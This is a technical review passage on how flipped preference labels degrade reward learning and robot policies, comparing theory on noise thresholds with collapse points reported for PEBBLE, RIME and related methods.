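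The information rule applies when the true reward determines every answer, as with an oracle, and the learner picks pairs whose answers it can't predict. It gives an upper limit for any learning method, and practical methods usually fall short of it.

The squared rule applies when the learner has to average answers that would vary even without flips, as they do on close pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. Flips multiply the signal, which is the distance of the vote share from one half, by $1-2\varepsilon$, but leave the random scatter of the votes about the same. Scatter in an average falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so restoring the original precision takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels.

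If two segments' rewards differ by 0.2, a labeller whose answers are never flipped picks the better one 55% of the time. By Xing's lower bound, any method then needs at least 81 labels to identify the better segment with at most a 5% chance of error. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the bound rises to about 510.

The squared rule also holds for learning a whole reward function in a simple case. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies labels that a program flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$ to protect the labellers' privacy. It assumes a fixed data set and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Its bound on the error in the weights is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed to guarantee a given error grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.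 The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid it.

Near 50% error, the first rule gives about 0.72 times the second, so the two almost agree. But both can overestimate how much information a label carries when one segment is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a large reward gap shows in how often a labeller picks the worse segment. Those choices are rare, so random flips obscure them. For a gap of 5 at 30% error, a label carries only about 0.5% as much statistical information about the size of the gap as a clean label does, though it still shows clearly which segment is better.

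### Where the threshold comes from

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gave the classic proof that learning is possible at any error rate below 50%. In its setting, a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is true, and receives random examples with labels that are wrong with probability ε.

A learner can safely discard every rule that contradicts an example only if the labels are clean, because sooner or later a wrong label will contradict the true rule. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, found the same weakness in a method for robot control that discards reward functions in batches. They proved that the method learns from a limited number of labels if all are correct, but that a single false label permanently rules out the true reward. The method therefore needs 100% label accuracy unless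 it allows for a set share of false labels in each batch, as they propose.

Angluin and Laird instead had the learner count disagreements and choose the rule with the fewest. Applied to rewards, a candidate that misranks a share $d$ of pairs disagrees with a share

$$d(1-\varepsilon)+(1-d)\varepsilon=\varepsilon+d(1-2\varepsilon)$$

of the labels. The true reward has $d=0$ and disagrees with a share ε, which is the lowest possible value. For example, a candidate that misranks 10% of pairs disagrees with 34% of the labels at 30% error, while the true reward disagrees with 30%. With enough labels, the learner can measure this difference of four points. At 50% error, every candidate disagrees with half the labels and counting is useless.

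The proof requires the errors to be random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random label flips at a fixed rate below 50%. If an adversary chooses the errors, however, the error rate is essentially a lower limit on the learned rule's error.

### Assumptions that fail in robot control

The first assumption to fail is that labels are plentiful. In a set of 100 labels, the candidate that misranks 10% of pairs differs from the true reward on about ten pairs. If they differ on exactly ten and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the candidate matches more labels than the true reward about 5% of the time. Among 1,000 such candidates, about 47 would fit the labels better than the true reward. With 1,000 labels, the two rewards differ on about 100 pairs, and the candidate almost never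 fits the labels better.

Pukdee and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the gap in reward between the two items in a pair. A learned reward ranks the pair correctly as long as its error on the gap is smaller than the gap itself. Flipped labels shrink the gaps and make the estimates less certain, so the learned reward misranks close pairs first. In their simulations with 16 items, choosing more informative pairs didn't help when the gaps were very small.

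Robot experiments use few labels by this standard. Under the squared rule, matching 500 clean labels on the Walker task would take 3,125 labels at 30% error, but Cheng and colleagues used 1,000. For hammering, matching 20,000 clean labels would take 125,000, and they used 80,000. The theory therefore predicts a drop in performance at 30% error with this many labels, even if every other assumption holds.

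A second assumption is that the reward model can't fit the errors. Counting disagreements works because the true reward disagrees with fewer labels than any rival, but a large enough neural network can reproduce every label in a small data set, including the wrong ones, and so have no disagreements. The guarantee from Natarajan and colleagues contains a term for the model's flexibility, and uniform errors multiply this term by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so flexibility weakens the guarantee more when labels are less accurate. In practice, the outcome also depends on when training stops, because, as Cheng and colleagues note, deep networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

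The proofs also assume that all pairs come independently from one fixed source. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) makes this assumption even for comparisons of whole trajectories. The assumption is false for PEBBLE, where earlier labels affect which pairs come next. An early wrong label can steer the robot away from the behaviour that later labels would need to cover. A changing policy also makes some comparisons far more common than others, for example if most pairs come from the same stage of training, and uniform errors can then reverse a ranking. None of the bounds above includes a term for this feedback, so theory doesn't predict how far it moves the point of collapse.

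Real errors are rarely uniform. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, an adversary who can change a fixed share of the labels causes an error in the learned reward that more labels cannot remove. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) instead limits the adversary to a fixed number of flips, which become a smaller share of the data as labels accumulate. People who label robot clips are not adversaries, but they don't err at random either. If their mistakes favour one kind of behaviour, the majority can be wrong on some pairs even when overall accuracy is well above 50%.

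## At what label accuracy does the trained robot fail?

In most experiments where the robot practises while it learns the reward, its return or success rate falls below half once label accuracy drops to somewhere between 80% and 60%, well above the 50% at which labels carry no information. In some tasks, the robot fails at accuracies above 80%. Two research teams that tested the same algorithm on the Walker found failure points about 13 percentage points apart.

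### Early experiments

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) covers nine video games and includes the effects of noisy human labels. The agent first imitated an expert's play and then trained on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips, with three runs per condition. In most runs, a program labelled the clips without error, using the game's true score. Even with these labels, an agent that had not seen the expert's play made no progress in two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Such games can't show how much harm wrong labels do, because the agent learns nothing even from correct ones.

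In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues set the label error rate themselves. They trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on four robot tasks, ten times each, with a teacher that flipped 10% of its labels. PrefPPO is their update of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. Both algorithms did fairly well when all the labels were correct, but often did poorly when 10% were flipped. Later papers cite this as evidence that 10% error is enough to degrade performance dramatically.

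B-Pref shows the size of the loss only in charts, but Cheng and colleagues give numbers for PEBBLE and for their own method, RIME, which filters out suspect labels. The table is based on the assumption that their error-free runs used the budgets they list for error rates below 20%.

| Task | PEBBLE, no errors | PEBBLE, 10% error | Loss | RIME, no errors | RIME, 10% error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
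| Walker (return) | 877 | 749 | 15% | 959 | 909 | 5% |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 | 292 | 53% | 678 | 484 | 29% |
| Button Press (success) | 100% | 93.1% | 7% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Hammer (success) | 37.5% | 36.6% | 2% | 56.0% | 46.5% | 17% |

PEBBLE's average loss is 19%, but the losses range from 2% to 53%. Each figure is a mean of five runs, and only PEBBLE's drop on the Quadruped is clearly larger than the variation between runs. There, its score fell by more than half, from 620 to 292, so PEBBLE had already collapsed on this task at 90% accuracy. It is therefore fair to say that 10% label error hurts performance on the Quadruped, but misleading to say so for Button Press.

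### Results at fixed label budgets

Besides their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues tested RIME and PEBBLE on four tasks at 10%, 20% and 30% error, with the same label budget at each error rate. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested error rates up to 40% on six tasks. They mainly studied structured error and included uniform error as a reference. At every error rate, they used the budgets that Cheng and colleagues had reserved for 30% error, which are two to four times as large as those in the fixed-budget runs above.

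The table uses the working definition of collapse for both sets of results, and each result is a mean of five runs. "Half" is half the result at the row's lowest error rate, and the last column gives the lowest tested error rate at which the result is below that value. On the manipulation tasks, Cheng and colleagues report success rates, while Li and colleagues report returns on the shaped reward, which reach the thousands.

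| Task and number of labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Half | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RIME, Cheng and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | – | 455 | not by 30% |
| Walker, 1,000 | – | 894 | 741 | 498 | 447 | 45% |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | – | 242 | 30% |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | – | 50% | 30% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | – | 23% | 30% |
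| **PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Walker, 500 | 749 | 490 | 230 | – | 375 | 30% |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 292 | 171 | 125 | – | 146 | 30% |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% | – | 47% | 20% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% | – | 18% | 30% |
| **RIME, Li and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Walker, 1,000 | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 | 424 | 30% |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 | 326 | 40% |
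| Quadruped, 4,000 | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 | 288 | 40% |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 3,806 | 3,395 | 2,782 | 1,238 | 1,903 | 40% |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | 3,467 | 1,331 | 1,718 | 220 | 1,733 | 20% |
| Hammer, 80,000 | 4,058 | 2,616 | 2,391 | 972 | 2,029 | 40% |
| **PEBBLE, Li and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Walker, 1,000 | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 | 432 | 40% |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 | 318 | 40% |
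| Quadruped, 4,000 | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 | 134 | 30% |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 2,216 | 1,103 | 259 | 237 | 1,108 | 20% |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | 850 | 217 | 115 | 37 | 425 | 20% |
| Hammer, 80,000 | 2,478 | 1,608 | 437 | 468 | 1,239 | 30% |

Li and colleagues ran the same six tasks with two more algorithms that build on PEBBLE. RUNE rewards the policy for exploring where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, and SURF enlarges the training set with pairs that the reward model labels. Including these, 32 series start at 10% error. In 24 of them, the result first falls below half between 20% and 40% error. Seven fall below half by 20%, all on Button Press or Sweep Into (pushing a ball into a hole). The last, RIME on the Walker with 500 labels, is still just above half at 30%.

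All 24 series that continue to 40% error are below half by that point. The only result in the table that is not a failure at 40% error comes from RIME with 1,000 labels on the Walker, in a series that starts at 20% error. For this case, Cheng and colleagues measured a return of 647 at 35% error, 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%.

Performance collapses suddenly on some tasks only. On the Cheetah, RIME's return declines fairly steadily, by roughly 80 to 165 for each additional ten points of label error. On Button Press, PEBBLE's success rate drops from 93% to 22% between one error rate and the next. The drop is sharp partly because an arm that stops just short of the button counts as a failure, even though it still earns most of the shaped reward. Li and colleagues report the shaped reward, and in their results PEBBLE's decline on the same task is spread over two steps in the error rate.

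Performance after a collapse also varies. At 40% error, Li and colleagues measured Walker returns of 120 with RIME and 127 with PEBBLE. These are no better than the 145 and 217 that Cheng and colleagues got from coin-toss labels, so by this measure the labels contributed nothing. RIME's return of 309 on the Cheetah is also below half, but that robot still runs to some extent.

### How precisely the data fix the point

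In nearly every row, the halfway line is based on results from labels that are already 10% wrong. If it were based on error-free results instead, the last column would change for only one of the eight rows from Cheng and colleagues that start at 10% error. PEBBLE on the Quadruped would move from 30% to 10%. Li and colleagues measured a similar return for it at 10% error (268 against 292), although they used twice as many labels. The table is therefore too optimistic about PEBBLE on this task, because the 30% figure marks where PEBBLE lost half of the little it had learned with 10% error.

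The spread between runs is a larger source of uncertainty. For RIME on the Quadruped, Li and colleagues report a mean return of 575 at 10% error, with a standard deviation of 270. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for that mean is about 240 to 910, so half of that mean could be anywhere from 120 to 455. The returns at 20% and 30% error are 328 and 313, both inside that range. RIME learns far less at 40% error than at 10%, but we can't tell from these results whether it collapsed before 20% or after 30%.

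On Sweep Into, RIME's return rises from 1,331 at 20% label error to 1,718 at 30%. The additional errors are unlikely to have caused the increase. The standard deviation at 30% is 2,078, larger than the mean, which suggests that one or two of the five runs succeeded and the others learned almost nothing.

The Hammer results show the same pattern. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, RIME's mean success rate at 20% error is 41%, with a standard deviation of 48 points. That is close to the largest spread possible for a rate with this mean, so probably two of the five robots nearly always succeeded and three nearly always failed. At 30% error, the mean is 1.8% and the standard deviation is 3.1 points, so all five failed. For someone training a single robot, the error rate on this task mostly affects the chance that training works at all.

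### Two measurements of RIME on the Walker

The two research teams report clearly different returns in one case, RIME on the Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% error. Over five runs each, Cheng and colleagues report a return of 741 (standard deviation 139), and Li and colleagues report 363 (standard deviation 177). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 140 to 610, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

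At both 20% and 30% error, Li and colleagues got lower returns from 1,000 labels than Cheng and colleagues got from 500.

The settings that both papers list are the same:

| Setting | Cheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in total, and per round | 1,000 and 100 | 1,000 and 100 |
| Steps between rounds | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Exploration steps before the first label | 9,000 | 9,000 |
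| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Choice of pairs | disagreement sampling | one of several rules, including disagreement |
| Ties | teacher never calls them | removed |
| Settings of RIME's filter | listed in full | RIME's, with "task-specific adjustments" |

The table of settings in the paper by Li and colleagues lists 1,000 comparisons as the total budget, but one sentence in the paper gives 1,000 "at every learning step". The total is more plausible. If the per-step figure were correct, their robot would have had many more labels, which should have raised its return.

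The removal of ties could make the same error rate more harmful if it also removed nearly equal pairs. But this would affect PEBBLE as well as RIME, and the two papers agree on PEBBLE:

| Method, task and labels | Error rate | Cheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIME, Walker, 1,000 | 20% | 894 | 633 |
| | 30% | 741 | 363 |
| | 40% | 498 | 120 |
| RIME, Cheetah, 1,000 | 40% | 247 | 309 |
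| RIME, Quadruped, 4,000 | 20% | 477 | 328 |
| | 30% | 301 | 313 |
| PEBBLE, Walker, 1,000 | 20% | 656 | 563 |
| | 30% | 431 | 535 |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped, 4,000 | 20% | 212 | 175 |
| | 30% | 165 | 130 |

Only RIME's return on the Walker differs between the two papers by clearly more than the spread between runs. PEBBLE's returns on the Walker are similar in both papers, so the simulator, the teacher and the budget are probably not the cause. RIME's returns agree on the Cheetah and, at 30% error, on the Quadruped, so its code probably works in general. The remaining explanation is something specific to RIME on the Walker, most likely its filter.

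Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that the filter is sensitive to its threshold. When they replaced the adaptive threshold with five fixed ones, at the same error rate and budget, the return on the Walker ranged from 98 to 468. They also warn that RIME is sensitive to one of its settings when labels are this scarce. A return of 363 is what one would expect from RIME with a badly set filter, and it is no better than the 431 they measured for PEBBLE, which has no filter. They analyzed RIME's settings on this same case, the Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% error, so the published settings may suit it unusually well.

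These results don't prove that the filter is responsible. Neither paper lists the total number of training steps among its settings, for example, and a difference there could affect one method more than another. Linear interpolation between neighbouring results puts RIME's collapse on the Walker at about 41% error in one paper and 28% in the other. The higher figure reflects what RIME can do when its settings fit the task, and the lower one is a better guide for someone applying it to a new task without knowing the error rate.

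### Task, budget and algorithm

The same straight-line estimate allows comparisons between tasks and algorithms within Li and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the error rate at which each series first falls to half its result at 10% error. Most of these estimates could easily be off by several percentage points.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 39% | 36% | 38% | 30% | 36% |
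| Quadruped | 31% | 29% | 36% | 31% | 32% |
| Walker | 28% | 33% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Hammer | 33% | 23% | 23% | 30% | 27% |
| Button Press | 36% | 20% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| Sweep Into | 18% | 17% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The task matters more than the algorithm here. Averages range from 18% to 36% across tasks, but only from 25% (SURF) to 31% (RIME) across algorithms. For every algorithm, Sweep Into is at or near the bottom and the Cheetah at or near the top.

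One likely reason the Cheetah tolerates label errors is that its reward rises steadily with its speed. A policy trained on a rough version of that reward still runs, but more slowly, and its return falls in proportion. On Sweep Into, the arm has to complete several stages in order, so a reward function that is wrong about one stage can keep the arm from completing the later ones.

How hard a task is to learn from error-free labels does not predict how many label errors it will tolerate. PEBBLE learns Button Press perfectly from error-free labels and Hammer only about a third of the time, yet in both papers it fails at a lower label error rate on Button Press than on Hammer.

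Li and colleagues also ran two tasks in which the learner judges images, at a few unevenly spaced error rates. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the return was about the same at 1% and 7% error (−23 and −22) but fell to −2,237 at 46%. With no results between 7% and 46%, this shows only that a very simple task also fails when label accuracy is close to chance. On a soccer task from Meta-World, the policy failed at 30%, 36% and 46% error.

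With a larger label budget, the robot tolerates a higher error rate before it fails. PEBBLE on the Walker crosses the halfway line at about 24% error with 500 labels in the runs by Cheng and colleagues, and at about 33% with 1,000 labels in those by Li and colleagues. The squared rule from the theory predicts about 32% for the larger budget, since 500 labels at 24% error and 1,000 labels at 32% error are each equivalent to roughly 130 clean labels. For RIME on the Quadruped, the rule predicts a rise from 26% to 33% when the budget doubles, and the estimate from Li and colleagues is 31%.

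The agreement is weak evidence because it relies on two papers and on estimates with wide margins of error. It also fails for PEBBLE on Hammer, where four times as many labels should have moved the failure point from 24% to 37% but left it at 23%. The switch from success rates to returns may explain part of that gap. Still, the Walker and Quadruped results suggest that a collapse at 25% or 30% error is often due to too few labels rather than a hard limit on accuracy.

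RIME tolerates more error than PEBBLE on five of the six tasks, but the difference is large only on Hammer and Button Press. Methods designed to need fewer labels can be less tolerant of wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues tested one such method, MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well it trains the network that estimates future rewards. On the Walker, MRN scored 914 and PEBBLE 877 with error-free labels, but MRN averaged 537 and PEBBLE 692 over five error rates up to 30%.

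SURF did worst in that comparison, with an average of 211. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because SURF trains on labels from its own reward model, so errors the model has learned become new training data. An algorithm that performs best with perfect labels may therefore be the wrong choice when a real person provides the labels.

The percentages in the table describe relative decline, so they can make a weak method look better than it is. On the Quadruped, RUNE loses half its return at 36% error and RIME at 31%, but RUNE's return at 10% error is only 247, compared with RIME's 575. At 30% error, RIME's return of 313 is still more than twice RUNE's 139.

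### Offline training

The robots discussed so far all practised in the simulator while the labels came in. One recent method that trains offline, from recordings alone, tolerates far more error. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) flipped labels at random on four Quadruped tasks (running, walking, standing and jumping). With 2,000 labelled pairs and five runs per condition, their method's average return declined gradually up to 20% error, where it was still above every rival method's. In a separate test over a wider range of error rates, performance dropped only as the rate approached 50%. They report these results as curves, so the halfway line can't be applied exactly.

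The method first trains on the recordings without labels to learn a compact description of which actions lead to which later states. It then uses the labels to find a short list of numbers, 50 for the Quadruped, that specifies the task within this description, while also fine-tuning the description. Most of the information needed about the robot's movement therefore comes from data with no label errors.

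The Quadruped task had many more labels than it needed. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of error-free pairs from 2,000 to 200, the average return fell by only about 10%. By the squared rule, 2,000 labels with a 34% error rate are as useful as about 200 error-free ones. The rule therefore predicts a loss of about 10% at that error rate, and a steep decline should begin only at higher rates. The two experiments built their pairs differently, so this is a rough check, but the prediction fits the late drop in return. It also fits the failures of PEBBLE and RIME, which had few labels beyond what they needed. Drawing pairs from fixed recordings helps too, because early wrong labels can't change the behaviour that later pairs show.

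Some of this tolerance could still come from the "survival instinct" of offline algorithms. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this by mainly using recordings from an agent that explored for novelty, instead of the D4RL collection. The drop in performance near 50% label accuracy shows that the labels contributed something. It is less clear how much, because the average covers four tasks, one of which is standing, and even a competing method that did poorly overall scored 458 out of 1,000 on that task.

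Offline training does not protect every method either. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) presents a method whose returns stay stable from 0% to 20% label error, and compares it with others trained on the same recorded data. On specific datasets, some of the others lost up to 73% of their performance within that range. That loss is well over half, so those methods had collapsed by the time label accuracy fell to 80%, as early as the most fragile methods trained online.

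## How do wrong labels damage the reward function and then the policy?

A wrong label affects the policy only through the reward model. An error there changes the estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the policy trains on those estimates. The robot then behaves differently, which changes the pairs of clips that people compare next. The damage can grow or shrink at each step, so label accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the robot will perform.

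### From one flipped label to the next comparison

Suppose the reward model gives the better of two Walker segments a total reward 5 higher than the other's, but the labeller picks the worse one. In training, the size of the gradient on this gap equals the difference between the label and the predicted probability. That difference is 0.007 for a correct label, which changes almost nothing, and 0.993 for the flipped label, about 150 times as large. The gradient affects all 50 steps of both segments, because the label does not show which steps mattered. It also affects similar states in clips that nobody has compared, since a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs.

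A single wrong label seldom changes which behaviour scores highest, because correct labels on similar pairs counteract it. The risk is greater for behaviour that few labels cover. If only three labels bear on crouching, for example, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 22% chance that most of them are wrong.

The next step is the value estimate. PEBBLE has a separate network, the Q-network, which estimates the total future reward that follows an action:

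$$Q(s,a)\approx \hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and γ is now the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Each estimate builds on the one for the next state, so an error in the reward for one state spreads back to the states that lead there and accumulates over time. If the reward model overrates crouching by 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, the estimated value of staying crouched can be too high by $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$. This teaches the Walker to crouch because the error applies only to crouching. The same error in every state would do no harm, since it would raise the value of all actions equally.

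PEBBLE relabels its stored experience each time it refits the reward model. This removes the errors of older reward models but applies the newest model's errors to all of that experience.

The program draws new pairs from the same store of clips, which fills up with the policy's recent behaviour. Once the Walker starts to crouch, more of the clips show crouching. If the program pairs these with clips of upright walking, even a labeller with 70% accuracy will usually mark the crouching as worse, and the new labels will correct the reward function. When both clips show crouching, the labeller can only judge which way of crouching is better. Correction stops after the last round of labels.

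### Losing the gains from pre-training

Cheng and colleagues let a Walker and a Quadruped explore for 20,000 steps, then switched to a reward model fitted to labels with a 30% error rate. Performance dropped at the switch. They attribute the drop to the Q-network, which learns from a biased reward and so gives the policy a poor learning signal that erases what the policy gained in pre-training. PEBBLE makes the drop worse because it keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the Q-network, so the policy follows estimates from a network that has learned only from the faulty reward.

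The wrong labels may not account for the whole drop. A reward model fitted to the first few labels would be rough even if every label were correct, and a change of reward can destabilize a policy by itself. Cheng and colleagues found that one of two ways of starting the reward model reduced the drop, but they tested both with 30% label error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

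### Measuring the learned function directly

A policy's return shows only the final effect of wrong labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) measured the learned function itself at several error rates. The robots are given the task reward and learn only a cost function from labels. This function measures how unsafe a trajectory is, and the robots must keep the average cost below a limit. In the navigation task, a small robot drives to a target, and each collision adds 1 to the cost. In the driving task, a car has to get past a blocked road.

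A program labelled pairs of trajectories by their true cost and marked trajectories as safe or unsafe, with a total budget of 20,000 queries. The researchers scored each learned cost function by the 2-Wasserstein distance between the distribution of its costs and the distribution of true costs. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, so zero means the two are identical. The baseline is a standard Bradley–Terry cost model. The new method adds a margin that pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories further above the limit.

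| Label error | Navigation, new method | Navigation, baseline | Driving, new method | Driving, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

In navigation, the new method's distance grows almost fivefold as the error rate rises from 0% to 30%. Each percentage point of error adds about 1.5 to the distance at first and about 2.2 on average up to 30%. At 10% error, the new method has lost about three quarters of the lead it had over a baseline trained on clean labels, and at 30% it is slightly worse than the baseline at the same error rate. This learned function gets worse from the first errors onwards, whereas a policy's success rate can stay high and then drop suddenly, as PEBBLE's does on Button Press.

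In driving, the distance grows by a factor of only 1.6 for the new method and 1.7 for the baseline. The researchers attribute this to lane lines and minimum distances between cars, which restrict the possible costs more than open ground does. The growth factors compare the two tasks more fairly than the distances do, because the cost limit is 20 in navigation and 0.1 in driving.

The paper gives no spread between runs for these distances, so small differences, such as 7.3 against 7.2, mean little. It also doesn't report how the policies performed with noisy labels. With clean labels, cost functions with larger distances produced policies that ended further from the cost limit on the three navigation tasks tested, but some of those policies were too cautious and others exceeded the limit.

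Their results also include a case where ranking accuracy did not show which policy would be unsafe. In a harder navigation task, where the robot has to press the right button, the baseline's cost model ranked 82% of pairs correctly and the new method's ranked 80%, a difference within the spread between runs. But the baseline's policy had an average cost of 50.8, well over the limit of 40, while the new method's policy averaged 37.5.

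Enforcing a limit on average cost requires knowing the size of the costs as well as their order. One collision often leads to more, so a few trajectories are far worse than the rest. A model can correctly rank these trajectories as the worst and still underestimate their costs. The estimated average can then fall within the limit when the true average exceeds it, so the policy takes too many risks.

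### Correct labels, failed policies

The policy can fail even if every label is correct and the reward model ranks new pairs almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

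The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to random behaviour. A program compared every pair by true reward, which gave 52,326 labels with no errors. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories, and trained a policy on it for a million steps. The results are averages of three runs.

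| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failed policies scored very well on the learned reward, so poor policy training does not explain their failures. On the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the successful one scored only 3.4.

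The reward models had relied on features that correlated with success in the recordings but did not cause it. In the reaching data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. This bonus hardly affected the ranking within the recorded range of speeds. But the new policy could exceed that range, and it learned to fold its arm and spin very fast.

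In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both values fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot received extra reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

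More labels of the same kind helped only partly. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% on feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on reaching and from 0% to 1% on scratching. The larger dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, since all the pairs come from the same 324 trajectories. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy but did not fix feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input.

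In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tried to expose such mistakes by labelling the robot's new behaviour, since a labeller who sees the arm spinning can mark it as bad. The policy still performed poorly after 50 further rounds, each adding comparisons of ten trajectories from the latest policy. The experiment doesn't show whether more rounds or a different choice of pairs would have worked.

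The researchers also looked for tasks on which reward learning goes wrong, so these tasks are not a random sample. The Half Cheetah, a running robot, was a partial exception. Its policy earned 2,968 when trained on a reward learned from 7,140 comparisons, and 3,447 when trained on the true reward. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, so there was little for the model to confuse. This may also help explain why a similar Cheetah task tolerated more label errors than any other task in the experiments on collapse.

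### Small errors that test pairs don't reveal

Tien and colleagues then added label errors with B-Pref's stochastic teacher at β = 1. The teacher was seldom wrong because whole trajectories differ a lot in total reward. In the cases where the researchers counted errors, fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong. The reward models were at least as accurate on test pairs as with error-free labels, but the policies did far worse.

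To find out why, they measured how far each learned reward was from the true one on the feeding task. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy, such as a change of scale. The result depends on which states go into the comparison:

| Teacher | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on states from policy training |
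|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Stochastic | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels is closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the policy later visits. An engineer who checked only the training data would therefore pick the worse reward function.

The differences are small and come from three runs on one task, so they support this account but don't prove it. A second measurement, the gap between the states in the training data and those the policy visited, gave mixed results. With label errors, the gap grew from 4.7 to 13.2 on the researchers' scale for feeding, but shrank slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7, for reaching with the largest data set.

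McKinney, Duan and colleagues examined a related failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where a learned reward works for the policy trained alongside it but not for a new policy trained from scratch. In PEBBLE, the reward model is trained mostly on behaviour that its own policy produced during training. A new policy can behave differently and reach states that no label covered. A good return from the original policy therefore doesn't prove that the reward function is right.

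### When reward accuracy predicts the policy's return

Other experiments found that more accurate reward models do produce better policies. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate a robot arm's progress from 1 to 5, based on a video of its attempt. They took versions from different stages of training, measured each one's average error on new attempts, and used each as the reward on three simulated manipulation tasks. The correlation between accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance.

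*ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method that learns how strong each preference is as well as which option is preferred. On three locomotion tasks and a highway-driving task, the method generally made the reward model more accurate, and the policies improved as well. These experiments used 5,000 comparisons and five runs per setting.

Differences in how the policies started may explain much of the contrast between *RoboReward* and the failures that Tien and colleagues found. The robots in *RoboReward* had already learned from demonstrations of the task, and the reward only refined their behaviour. They were less likely to stray into behaviour that the reward model had never seen, so its accuracy on recorded attempts was a fair guide to its accuracy in use. The reward models also ranged from untrained to fully trained, and a wide range makes a correlation between accuracy and policy performance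 easier to find. Accuracy may predict much less among models that all rank more than 90% of pairs correctly. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

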